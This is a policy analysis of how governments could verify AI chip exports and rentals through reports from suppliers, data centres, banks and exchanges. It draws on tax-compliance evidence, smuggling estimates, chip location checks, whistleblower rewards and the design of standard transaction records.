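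A landlord could report how much power capacity it had leased out and when the machines arrived. If a company owns its buildings, it usually still has an electricity supplier, which could report how much power the site uses. In standard eight-chip systems, 100,000 H100s draw about 128 megawatts before cooling. If a site regularly used twice what its declared chips and their cooling needed, officials would have reason to ask what else was using power.

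Electricity consumption is a poorer guide to how chips are used. Heim and colleagues explain that a chip draws far more power when working than when idle, but that the draw does not rise in proportion to the number of calculations. Hourly readings might help distinguish training from running a chatbot, since a long training run can keep demand steady, while a chatbot's demand varies with the number of users through the day. A company could hide this pattern by giving idle chips other work, and if it generated its own electricity, only its fuel supplier would have an outside record. An electricity supplier has little reason to lie about a meter reading, though it may not want to upset one of its largest customers.

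BIS already requires some self-reporting that outsiders could help to check. According to Avellar and Grunewald, foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance to receive chips, known as Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventories and report twice a year. A government could compare these inventories with the supplier's delivery records and the site's metered electricity use. It would still need an inspection or trustworthy measurements from the chips themselves to find out what the chips had been doing, but it could use the outside reports to identify which sites were large enough to justify either step.

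### Banks and markets for compute

A bank sees who paid whom, and it already checks its customers and reports suspicious payments. It usually can't tell from a transfer whether a data centre was selling AI computing time, storage or space. A lender that has taken servers as security for a loan has better information, because it wants to know which machines they are and where they are kept. It shares the regulator's interest in keeping them there, since it loses its security if they are smuggled away. But if its report led to the borrower losing an export licence, the borrower might not repay the loan.

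Brokers and online marketplaces that match owners of spare chips with renters know both parties, the chip model, the hours and the price, but they handle only part of the trade. The *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) from the CFTC, the US futures regulator, describes the compute market as fragmented, with prices set mainly in opaque deals between two parties.

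Exchanges want to create a public price. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set out contracts on the rental prices of Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. Each contract covers 730 chip-hours, or one chip for an average month, so the Irish company could use 1,000 contracts to protect itself against a rise in the price of a month's rental. CME planned to begin trading on 5 October 2026, but *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that it would not have approval in time. At the end of October, exchanges were still preparing to launch and the CFTC had more than 100 responses to consider, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief, Terry Duffy, complained that CME faced a long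 review while Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product.

Compute futures would produce plenty of transaction data, but it would cover bets on rental prices rather than the rentals themselves. CME's contracts settle in cash, so one trader pays another and nobody delivers any compute. The exchange, which the CFTC oversees, would know who had made each trade, but that could be a hedge fund that owns no chips. Silicon Data, a private company, collects the rental prices from cloud providers, data centres and private rental markets, according to 杨's *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. It can compile a price index without the name of the customer's parent company. A contract that ended with the delivery of computing time would leave a more useful record, because someone would have to note who supplied it and who received it, but the CFTC expects most contracts to settle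 in cash at first.

### Comparing the candidates

Specialised filing firms could make reporting practical for small resellers with no compliance staff, as customs brokers do for small importers. They don't see the transactions first-hand, but a firm that filed for both the distributor and the data centre could compare their records before sending them. The firm might lose clients if it asked too many questions, but it could also lose any official approval it held if it didn't check their records carefully enough.

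| Candidate | What it sees | What it misses | How many | What honest reporting means for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricator | Chips made for each designer | Buyers and users | Very few | Little to lose |
| Chip designer | First buyers; perhaps chip locations | Resales and renters | Few | Possible lost sales and added liability |
| Server builder | Serial numbers and first delivery | Later buyers and use | Few large ones | Possible lost sales and added liability |
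| Distributor or reseller | Supplier and next buyer | Use after the sale | Few distributors, many resellers | Costly if it profits from diversion |
| Freight forwarder | Route and delivery address | Contents, later moves and use | Thousands | Little to lose unless clients object |
| Data-centre landlord | Tenant, arrival of machines, power | The tenant's customers | Many | May lose a tenant |
| Cloud provider | Customer, chips and hours | Code, data and hidden owners | A few giants, many smaller firms | May lose customers but protects its chip supply |
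| Electricity supplier | Power drawn by the site | Chips, customers and type of work | Usually one per site | Little to lose |
| Bank or lender | Payments; machines pledged for loans | Use, and machines bought without loans | Many | May endanger a loan |
| Compute broker | Both parties, hours and price | Private deals | Varies by market | May lose trade to private deals |
| Futures exchange | Traders and prices | Chips and their users | Few | Little to lose |
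| Filing firm | What its clients send | Anything they leave out | As many as governments approve | May lose clients but protects its approval |

In the running example, reports from the server builder in Taiwan and the data centre in Malaysia would cover every transfer. The builder buys the chips from the designer and sells the servers to the distributor. The data centre buys the servers from the distributor and rents them to the Irish company. If both list serial numbers, officials can also use their reports to check the distributor, which files nothing. If the builder reported selling 125 servers and the data centre reported receiving only 100, officials would know to ask the distributor about the other 25.

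However, with only these two reporters, governments would depend on the data centre alone for information about the rental and the customer's parent company, and the data centre stands to lose the customer by reporting it. If the data centre's bank also reported, officials would learn the payer's name and the amount paid, and could compare that amount with the declared number of chips and the going rate.

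## When do third-party reports tell the truth?

Hardly any company has had to report compute transactions, so nobody has measured how accurately companies would do it. Tax offices have relied on reports from employers and banks for decades, and economists have found that people declare nearly all the income that someone else reports for them. Such reports help much less when the reporter and the taxpayer both profit from a lie, or when the taxpayer can change another figure that nobody else reports, and both situations occur in the chip trade.

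### The evidence from tax

The best experiment, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), covered a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people from both halves.

Danish employers, banks and pension funds send their figures straight to the tax authority, which enters them on each person's return in advance. The auditors found that people had evaded tax on well under 1% of this income but had left out roughly 40% of the income that no one else reported. The letters led people to declare more self-reported income but had no measurable effect on the income others reported, where there was almost nothing left to correct. Most Danes seem to declare their salaries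 because they couldn't get away with hiding them.

The experiment can miss income that a third party fails to report, a limitation that matters for compute. If an employer pays part of a salary in cash and neither side mentions it, an auditor may never find it. The figure of under 1% therefore measures how faithfully people declare what a third party has reported, and is much weaker evidence on whether the third party reported everything.

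According to the US Internal Revenue Service's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), people misreport 1% of income such as wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. They misreport 6% of income that outsiders report without withholding tax, and 55% of income with little or no outside reporting, such as a sole trader's profits. The 6% is a better guide to compute than the 1%, because a data centre that reported a rental would not also withhold tax. The nearest equivalent to withholding would be a supplier keeping back the servers until officials had confirmed the buyer.

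These rates are old and partly estimated. They come from audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, and the IRS assumes that behaviour has not changed since. An update due in autumn 2025 is late, and Johnson criticises the delay in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The IRS also adds an allowance for cheating that its auditors missed. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the IRS doesn't know whether its method makes this allowance too high or too low. The data are especially limited for foreign and illegal activity, which is the activity most like chip smuggling.

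Some of the gap between 1% and 55% may also reflect differences between the people rather than the reporting, since someone who wants to hide income can choose to work for themselves. An experiment in Chile avoids this problem by comparing transactions instead of people. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) describes Dina Pomeranz's study of audit threats sent to randomly chosen firms paying value-added tax. The threats had much less effect on sales that both buyer and seller reported than on other sales, presumably because firms were already declaring the former.

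The main warning comes from Ecuador, where accurate third-party reports of firms' revenue brought in little more tax because no third party was reporting the firms' costs. In *Dodging the Taxman* (2017), Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal studied what happened when the tax authority told firms that their declared revenue fell short of what other sources indicated. The firms corrected their revenue, often to exactly the figure the authority had given them, but they also raised their declared costs by about 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A firm that declared another $100,000 in sales therefore added only about $4,000 to its taxable profit.

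A data centre could respond in the same way. If its supplier had reported the serial numbers of 1,000 chips, it would have to admit to holding 1,000 chips. But the November rule exempts rentals for commercial recommender systems, and only the data centre and its customer can say what the customer is running. A data centre with a Chinese-owned customer could therefore report the chips, the hours and the parent company correctly but misstate the use.

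### Why a large employer struggles to hide wages

Fines for tax evasion are modest and audits are rare, yet large firms don't collude with their staff to underreport wages and share the tax they save. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez built a model to explain this, and argue that too many people would know about the scheme.

In the model, a firm's N employees decide together what wages to report. The firm needs accurate records to function, so everyone in it knows both the true wages and the false ones. The government cannot detect the fraud on its own, but each employee has a small chance, ε, of revealing it, perhaps after a quarrel with the boss, out of conscience, or through a slip in front of an inspector. Once anyone does, the government can use the true records to prove the fraud and collect the missing tax, plus a fine of θ times that tax.

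If each of a firm's N employees independently has a chance ε of talking, the chance of exposure is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Hiding a dollar of tax saves a dollar, but a firm that is exposed must pay that dollar plus a fine of θ dollars. Cheating therefore has no expected gain once (1 − ε)^N is at or below θ/(1 + θ). If each employee has a 1% chance of talking and the fine equals the tax, that happens at 69 employees. In a firm of five, the chance of exposure is only about 5%, so the fine would have to exceed nineteen times the tax to deter cheating.

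Another version of the model replaces accidents with a reward: the government pays informers a share, δ, of everything it recovers. An employee will keep quiet only if their part of the hidden income is at least a share δ of the total. Since the parts add up to the total, at most 1/δ people can each have enough to keep quiet. A 10% reward would break up any scheme with more than ten people, and a 30% reward any scheme with more than three.

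A firm can respond by telling fewer people about the evasion. The model then predicts that only a handful of the best-paid employees will evade tax, and in a very large firm their wages are a negligible part of the payroll. Kleven and colleagues think this resembles illegal corporate tax shelters, which only a few accountants may understand. They also cite evidence from Mexico that third-party reporting of payroll taxes works better in larger firms, as the model predicts.

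### How well the model fits the chip trade

Large server builders and cloud providers meet the condition about records. They need serial numbers for repairs and usage logs for bills, and many employees see both. A cloud provider that kept a false set of usage logs for one customer would have to hide it from its engineers, billing staff and salespeople, any of whom might leave for a competitor.

Diverting a shipment takes far fewer people. Someone has to place the order and someone has to redirect the crates, but most staff at the builder, distributor and shipping company see an ordinary sale. If five people know, the chance of exposure in the example above is 5%, even if the companies employ thousands.

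A few people colluding can also hide a larger share of the total in compute than in tax. Wages are spread over a whole workforce, so a few evaders barely affect the total, but chips move in large lots, and a single secret deal between two people could involve all 1,000 chips in the running example. The model's result that the share of evasion shrinks towards zero as firms grow therefore doesn't apply to chip sales.

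One insider's tip also can't settle a case as easily when the evidence is abroad. The model assumes that the government can verify a tip. A tax inspector can usually demand to see the books of a firm in the same country, but a BIS officer following up a tip in Malaysia depends on Malaysian cooperation. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) cites reports that Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments restrict BIS investigations inside China.

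The model also assumes that a firm cannot force its employees to keep quiet. Kleven and colleagues make an exception for organised crime, which can threaten severe retaliation. A smuggling ring might be able to make similar threats, or it might recruit relatives and old associates, who are not very likely to talk and whose decisions to talk are not independent of one another.

Finally, Kleven and colleagues point out that a large firm can avoid some taxes by contracting work out to small firms that keep poor records. The chip trade already has this structure, because the few large distributors sell through many small resellers. A distributor's books can therefore be accurate and still not show the sale that matters, because a reseller made it.

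Even without collusion, an honest reporter can be wrong. According to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2.9 million AI chip dies (the silicon at the core of each chip) from TSMC. TSMC deals directly with the companies that order its chips, so it was well placed to check who they were. But if it had reported a front company as the customer, the report would have been accurate as far as TSMC could tell. The scheme was exposed when TechInsights, a research firm that takes chips apart, examined a Huawei processor and concluded that TSMC had made the silicon. TSMC then reported the matter to the US authorities (Grunewald 2025, *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*), but most of the dies were gone by then.

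### How much smuggling there is

A government could tolerate a few dishonest resellers if they diverted very few chips, but Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They estimate that these chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year, with a median of 10%.

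The range is so wide because the evidence is indirect. Grunewald and Fist used reported cases in a probabilistic model to estimate how many others went unreported, and the result depends heavily on how typical the reported cases are. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. But sellers can exaggerate their stock or advertise the same chips twice, and Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. A Chinese start-up founder separately guessed that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country.

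In 2023, the same two researchers had estimated a median of 12,500 smuggled chips for 2024, assuming a concerted smuggling effort. Press reports of much larger deals then led them to an estimate eleven times as high. They also write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, which is hard to reconcile with their range, which starts at 10,000. The lower figure seems the safer minimum. Epoch AI's total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents does not show which minimum is right, because it covers a longer period and includes only public allegations.

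Prices also suggest that smugglers faced little risk of losing a shipment. According to press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, smuggled chips in 2024 did not cost much more than chips bought legally in the United States, and delivery took weeks rather than months. If the risk had been serious, smugglers would presumably have charged more to cover it.

The individual cases vary a good deal in how much stands behind them.

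| Case | Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| People tied to Super Micro | Three men conspired to smuggle servers to China and deceived inspectors with replicas | An indictment by US prosecutors in New York in 2026, which is an accusation |
| Arrests in Singapore | Three people diverted AI servers worth US$390 million | Arrests in early 2025 after an anonymous tip, which show suspicion |
| One order for a Chinese customer | A smuggler handled 2,400 H100s worth US$120 million | Press reporting |
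| Servers for Russia | An Indian pharmaceutical company passed on nearly 9,000 AI chips worth about US$300 million | Press reporting |
| TSMC and Huawei | Front companies obtained TSMC's silicon for Huawei | Physical examination of a Huawei chip, followed by TSMC's own report to the authorities |

The Huawei case has the best physical evidence, though a dismantled chip shows only who made it, not who knew where it was going. In the Super Micro case, the alleged dummy servers bear directly on third-party reporting. Prosecutors also say one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm while the inspectors were there. These remain allegations unless a court convicts the men. If they are true, the inspectors had a seller's records, a list of serial numbers and a building full of matching machines, all of which were wrong.

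Without a reliable figure for current smuggling, a government that saw known cases fall after it introduced a reporting system could not tell whether reporting had reduced smuggling or smugglers had become better at hiding it.

### A second report of the same deal

Value-added tax works as well as it does partly because buyers and sellers have opposite incentives to misreport. A seller pays tax on its sales and wants to understate them, while a buyer deducts the tax on its purchases and wants to overstate them. If both report the sale, each has a reason to contradict the other's false report. Kleven and colleagues add that a small firm will struggle to evade the tax as long as a large business further down the chain needs to record the purchase correctly.

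When a shipment is diverted, both parties to the illegal sale want the same false statement reported. Suppose the Singaporean distributor in the running example sends 25 of its 125 servers to China. An honest data centre would report only 100, which would expose the gap. But if the data centre is involved in the diversion, it will report 125, and the figures will match.

A second report is therefore more useful the less its author has to do with the author of the first. Two subsidiaries with the same owner would add almost nothing to each other's reports. A freight company's delivery record or an electricity meter reading would be better evidence. The 25 missing servers should draw about 255 kilowatts, a fifth of the expected load, but an official would need to know how heavily the other machines were being used before relying much on the difference.

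Some lies about a rental would help one party but hurt the other. The Irish company wants to record the rent as a business expense, so it has reason to report the full price, while the data centre might prefer to declare less revenue. Neither has a tax reason to reveal who owns the Irish company. The two reports should therefore be more reliable on price and hours than on ownership, even if governments in both countries compare them.

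### Checking the hardware itself

A report about a chip, unlike a report about wages, describes an object that still exists, so someone can check where it is. Avellar and Grunewald describe two ways to do this that don't require an inspector to travel.

One way to check a chip's reported location is to time a signal to the chip and back. Recent AI chips each contain a secret cryptographic key that they can use to prove their identity. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away, which is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26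 milliseconds.

A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one could mean that the chip is in China or that the connection is congested or takes a roundabout route. Avellar and Grunewald also warn of deliberate interference. Fast private lines could make a chip seem closer than it is if the check relied on typical internet speeds, and anyone who gained control of the measuring server could falsify the results. They suggest placing many of these servers near countries with a high risk of diversion.

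The method costs little compared with the chips, and developers have already built a basic version for the H100. Nvidia's own version will reportedly come first to its newer Blackwell chips. The House of Representatives' version of the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported chips, passed the Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. But the check only works while a chip is installed and connected to a network, so a chip that is in a warehouse or that its owner has disconnected sends no reply. Officials would need a list of the chips that should be replying before they could treat a missing reply as a warning.

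Under the other method, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check and return them. The deadline is short so that an owner whose chips are in another country would struggle to bring them back in time.

A small sample can reveal a large diversion. If a fraction m of the chips is missing and BIS asks for k chips, the chance that the request includes at least one missing chip is about 1 − (1 − m)^k. In the running example, 25 missing servers would be 200 of the 1,000 chips, so a request for ten chips would have an 89% chance of including a missing one. If only ten chips were missing, the chance would be about 10%. The method is therefore much better at detecting the loss of a whole shipment than the theft of a few chips.

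The burden on owners depends on the size of the site. Avellar and Grunewald expect it to be small because data centres already replace faulty chips. A fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year anyway, so ten more would hardly matter. The running example's data centre replaces four or five a year, so one request for ten would triple its usual number. BIS could lend it spare chips in the meantime, as Avellar and Grunewald propose.

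The government would have costs too. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can spot a chip carrying another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The scheme would also need a central registry of who owns which chip, and foreign resellers might not keep it up to date.

Both methods would have made the deception alleged in the Super Micro case harder. A replica with the right sticker might pass a visual inspection, but it could not sign a reply with the original chip's key. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors first check serial numbers, then verify the identity of a sample of working chips cryptographically. How often inspectors should visit is a question for the certification of intermediaries.

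Neither method identifies the customer. A chip that responds promptly from Malaysia, or is brought to the embassy on time, could have been used by a Chinese-owned company all year.

### Rewards for insiders

Only an insider is likely to know that a customer's declared owner is a front, or that what the customer calls a "recommender system" is something else. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that two senators introduced in April 2025 and two House members introduced in December, would pay insiders for such information. Anyone whose original information led to penalties of more than $1 million could receive 10% to 30% of the money. Foreigners could claim rewards, informants could stay anonymous, and BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a tip was credible.

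The bill copies a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. Grunewald reports that the SEC has paid informants more than $2.2 billion. Since each gets between 10% and 30% of the penalty, he calculates that they helped bring in between $7 billion and $22 billion. Rewards therefore produce cases, but these figures don't measure how much fraud they prevent. Grunewald calls the effect on violations "understudied", though he cites some research suggesting the programme has reduced false financial reporting.

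In the running example, 25 diverted servers would be worth about US$6.1 million. BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction, so the maximum penalty would be about $12.3 million and the reward would be between $1.2 million and $3.7 million. If the distributor made a 20% profit on the servers and four people shared it equally, each would have about $300,000, and any of them could get at least four times as much by going to BIS.

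In theory, then, the reward could break up even a very small conspiracy, but BIS would pay informants only from penalties it had collected, and collecting them can be difficult. Grunewald says that chip smuggling often involves small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. These resellers may have no assets in the United States and too little money to pay a large fine. An employee who knows this would be risking a job, and perhaps more, for a reward that might never be paid. The reward is likely to work better inside a large server builder or distributor, which has more potential informants and enough money to pay a fine.

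In theory, a government could break up a conspiracy of just two people by forgiving one informer and paying them a small part of what the other owed. If both came forward, it would choose one at random. Kleven and colleagues discuss this scheme but doubt that it would work in practice, because the informer could still lose a job or a business partner, and a small payment would not make up for that. The same objection applies to a reseller and a buyer who expect to do many more deals together.

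Opponents of whistleblower programmes worry that employees will exaggerate, or go to the government without first telling the company. The SEC requires informants to swear that their information is true, bans people who file frivolous reports, and gives credit to those who raise the problem internally first. IAPS notes that three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers in the 2021 financial year had already tried to report internally. An insider could also lure an employer into a violation to report it, but Grunewald found no known example of this in other successful programmes.

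Some people come forward without a reward. The arrests in Singapore followed an anonymous tip and came before the bill was introduced in Congress. But one tip cannot show how many other insiders stayed silent.

### Wages and cash sales in the running example

The designer's sale of 1,000 chips to the server builder is the transaction most like a wage that an employer reports. Both companies are large and need accurate records of the chips, and an official could check their reports against the fabricator's production figures. The official could therefore rely on the number of chips and the identity of the buyer with some confidence.

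The builder's report that it sold 125 servers to the distributor is nearly as reliable about how many servers it sold and to whom. It is less reliable about their final destination, because the builder mostly repeats what the distributor has told it. If that was false, a few employees who knew could keep quiet without changing any other figure in the accounts.

The distributor's sale to the data centre is the closest to a cash sale. If the distributor is small and the data centre is willing to collude, two or three people can agree to file matching false reports. But unlike cash, the servers have serial numbers and must be kept somewhere. Location checks and return requests could make this sale one of the easier ones to verify, if someone outside the deal, such as the server builder, had already reported which chips to look for.

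A report of the rental is more reliable about some facts than others. The hours and the price are like wages, because both companies record them and the two have different tax interests. The Irish company's use of the chips is like the declared costs in Ecuador, because it can be misreported even when the chips are counted correctly. Reports of who the Irish company's parent is are even less reliable if both companies want to hide it. Checking the chips won't reveal the parent, and an insider at the data centre may not know who it is.

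If a Chinese group later buys the Irish company, the data centre is a poor source on the purchase too, because it could lose the customer by reporting honestly. The lawyers who handle the purchase and the Irish officials who review it are not part of the compute trade, but they have no stake in the servers, so their records are more like an employer's report.

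## What should a record contain, and how long should it be kept?

A government can match two reports of a sale only if both describe it in the same terms. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that China's customs figures show 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan's show going to China. The figures differ because China records where the goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them. If a server built in Taiwan goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan reports an export to Malaysia and China reports an import from Taiwan.

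Nanos and colleagues think many of these machines are restricted AI servers, because the Indonesian and Malaysian figures work out at US$350,000 to US$450,000 a unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. That is suggestive, but the customs category also includes ordinary servers, and national totals can't identify individual suspicious machines. To do that, officials would need a record of each transaction, with the same fields on both sides.

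### The fields

The table shows such a record for the rental in the running example, with invented details. No government uses this form yet, though companies already hold most of the facts in it.

| Field | Entry for the rental | Problem it solves | Where the fact exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction identifier | One code, which both companies quote | Pairing two reports of one deal, and not counting it twice | Nowhere. A US export filing has a number, but only for one shipment leaving the country |
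| Parties | Names, registration numbers and addresses of the data centre and the Irish company | Similar names and front companies | Export filings, invoices, customer checks |
| Ultimate parents | Each parent's name and headquarters, the owners' shares, and the date of the check | Restricted buyers behind local subsidiaries | Customer checks, some licence applications |
| Chip model and serial numbers | H100, SXM version; 1,000 serial numbers | Missing, swapped or twice-sold chips | Server builders' records, data-centre inventories |
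| Quantity | 1,000 chips in 125 servers | Partial diversion, and thresholds | Export filings, invoices |
| Place of installation | Address of the building, and any linked sites | Invoices sent to an office in another country | Delivery records, some licence files |
| Start and end of access | 1 March 2027 to 29 February 2028 | Total use, and rentals that outlast a change of owner | Contracts and bills |
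| Declared use | Training a language model | Telling exempt and forbidden uses from the rest | End-use statements |
| Licence number | The US licence for delivery to Malaysia | Deliveries beyond what the licence allows | Export filings, licence files |
| Price | US$2.50 per chip-hour | Undeclared chips and understated revenue | Invoices |

The shared identifier would be the only wholly new field. Regulators of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, needed one when they began collecting reports from both sides of each trade. They adopted a code of up to 52 characters and fixed rules for which party creates it. In the compute trade, the seller or landlord could create the code, since it already issues the invoice. Without a shared code, an official would have to match reports by date, price and company name, and could easily mistake two orders of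 125 servers in the same week for one.

Serial numbers connect one deal with the next. If the server builder, the distributor and the data centre all list the same 1,000 numbers, an official can follow the chips from Taiwan to Malaysia even though each sale has its own code. Serial numbers work less well for rentals, because a cloud provider may move a customer between identical machines several times a day. It makes more sense there to report the model, quantity and site, and to keep the log of which machines the customer used. The example can list serial numbers only because the Irish company has rented every server.

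Naming one parent company is not always enough, because the customer may be a joint venture that two companies own equally, or a person may control it. Avellar and Grunewald would collect the whole ownership structure in high-risk cases, including shareholding percentages, directors and top executives. The record should also include the date of the ownership check, because ownership can change within months.

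It would also help if the reporter marked how it knew each fact. The server builder reads the serial numbers off its own machines but learns the final destination only from the distributor. An official who saw both facts on the same form, with nothing to distinguish them, would tend to trust them equally. The reporter could label each fact "observed", "from documents" or "stated by the customer" with little effort, and an auditor would then know where to start.

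Export files already contain much of this information, under different reference numbers. Avellar and Grunewald propose tracing a random sample of chips through licences, purchase orders, invoices, transport documents and the warehouse's record of arrival. They consider this method weak against a determined smuggler, since companies can forge documents. They also propose that BIS run software that compares customer checks with licences and shipping records, and flags any large customer whose check is missing or covers the wrong building. The software could only work if companies filed in a standard, machine-readable form, and it could not use a scanned letter saying that the customer is reputable.

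Some licence conditions can be checked only by adding up many records. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule on sales to China limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what customers receive for use in the United States. An official can check compliance with that limit only by sorting quantities by place of use. The rule also requires an outside laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States, so the chip-model field could record the laboratory's finding as well as the seller's statement.

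The record has no field for the customer's code, data or finished model. An official doesn't need them to check who had how many chips, where and for how long, and customers would resist handing them over.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

Total processing performance lets officials add up chips of different kinds. The measure dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). To calculate it, one multiplies the chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The SXM version of the H100, which goes into eight-chip servers, can perform about 989.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

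989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830 TPP

With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast, but each number is half as long, so multiplying speed by length gives the same result. If the results differ for a particular chip, the highest one counts. The formula in the regulation starts with a 2 because it counts multiply-and-add steps, each of which is two operations. Manufacturers' published speeds normally include that doubling.

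There are two easy ways to get the figure wrong. One is to copy the speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. Nvidia's data sheets often give this speed, which is double the one the regulation uses and would produce a figure of 31,660 TPP per chip. The other is to record only the name "H100". The plug-in card version is slower, at about 12,100 TPP, so the record needs the exact model.

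The threshold in the November 2026 rule is 12,000,000 TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 758 chips

In practice, a data centre crosses the threshold with its 95th eight-chip server, for a total of 760 chips. With the plug-in version of the chip, it would need about 992. The 1,000 chips in the running example come to 15.83 million TPP, almost a third over the threshold. If the operator split them evenly between two unlinked data centres, each would have about 7.9 million TPP and neither would reach the threshold.

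If the two sites are linked, the operator must add them together. Morrison Foerster note that a digital link can count. An ordinary internet connection presumably isn't enough, since every data centre has one. The link seems to count if the operator runs the sites as one, and the operator may be able to change that by reconfiguring its software, without moving any servers. An official who has only the two street addresses would not notice the change. The place field should therefore list any linked sites and the date each link began, and the operator should have to update it.

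Some cases remain unclear. The Irish company might rent 500 chips from each of two unrelated operators and connect them itself, in which case neither operator runs both sites and each may be unaware of the other. It is also unclear whether an operator must add together two unrelated Chinese-owned customers that each rent 500 chips in the same building. The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule refers to access for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. The law firms' summaries differ in the same way. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to an entity, and Morrison Foerster's summary refers to companies. Added together, the two rentals total 15.8 million TPP and require a licence application, while counted separately they are 7.9 million each and require none. Morrison Foerster advises companies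 to address the threshold and the method of aggregation in their comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Records that list each customer and parent separately would support either calculation.

### From capacity to use

TPP measures capacity, so a customer who rents 1,000 chips for an hour counts the same as one who rents them for a year. Rules on training runs depend instead on the total number of operations. Avellar and Grunewald multiply the chip's top speed by its utilisation (the share of top speed it actually reaches), the seconds of use and the number of chips. For the running example's 30-day rental at 40% utilisation, that gives:

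10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP

Since the formula only multiplies, a percentage error in any one factor causes the same percentage error in the total. Utilisation is the factor a provider is least likely to know. If true utilisation is 50% and the provider assumes 40%, the reported total is a fifth too low.

| Utilisation | FLOP in 30 days | Days to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
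| 30% | 0.78 × 10^24 | 386 |
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^24 | 289 |
| 50% | 1.30 × 10^24 | 231 |

This hardly matters for a single month, because all three figures are far below the European Union's notification threshold of 10^25, but over a long rental it determines whether the Irish company passes that threshold within a year.

The length of the numbers used in training can cause a larger error. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers can perform about twice as many with 8-bit numbers, which would bring the month's total to about 2.1 × 10^24 operations at the same utilisation. TPP would not change, because the shorter length cancels the higher speed. A provider that cannot see which format its customer is using could therefore be wrong by a factor of two, even if it measured everything else perfectly.

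Avellar and Grunewald would let providers that cannot measure utilisation use a standard assumption, which is reasonable as long as the record lists the assumption separately from the measurements. An official who later learns the true utilisation can then correct the compute estimate if the record contains 720,000 chip-hours and "40%, assumed", but not if it contains only "10^24 FLOP".

### Where to set the reporting threshold

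A government may want reports on deals much smaller than those that need a licence, because a buyer can build a large cluster from small orders. If sellers reported only orders above 758 chips, the data centre in the example could place two orders of 500 and neither would be reported.

The AI Diffusion Rule, now withdrawn, dealt with this by adding shipments together. According to Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, one of the rule's exemptions allowed each final recipient up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year (about 1,700 H100s), in any number of shipments. The exemption did not cover sales through distributors. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) explains that a much higher running total, 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), triggered a filing with BIS before export.

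Under a calendar-year limit, a buyer could have taken 1,600 H100s in December and another 1,600 in January, and stayed within the exemption both times. Counting over any twelve consecutive months would prevent this. The count should also include all companies with the same ultimate parent, or a buyer could get around the limit by registering a second subsidiary.

Orders split between sellers are harder to deal with, because each seller knows only its own sales. If sellers had to report only customers who bought at least 100 chips from them, a buyer could get more than 758 chips from eight sellers, with no more than 99 from each, without a single report. If sellers instead reported every sale of a complete server, the government could add up each buyer's purchases, and splitting an order would no longer hide the total. The extra work would be modest for exporters, who already file reports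 for ordinary goods worth a hundredth as much as an AI server, but harder for a small reseller that has never exported anything.

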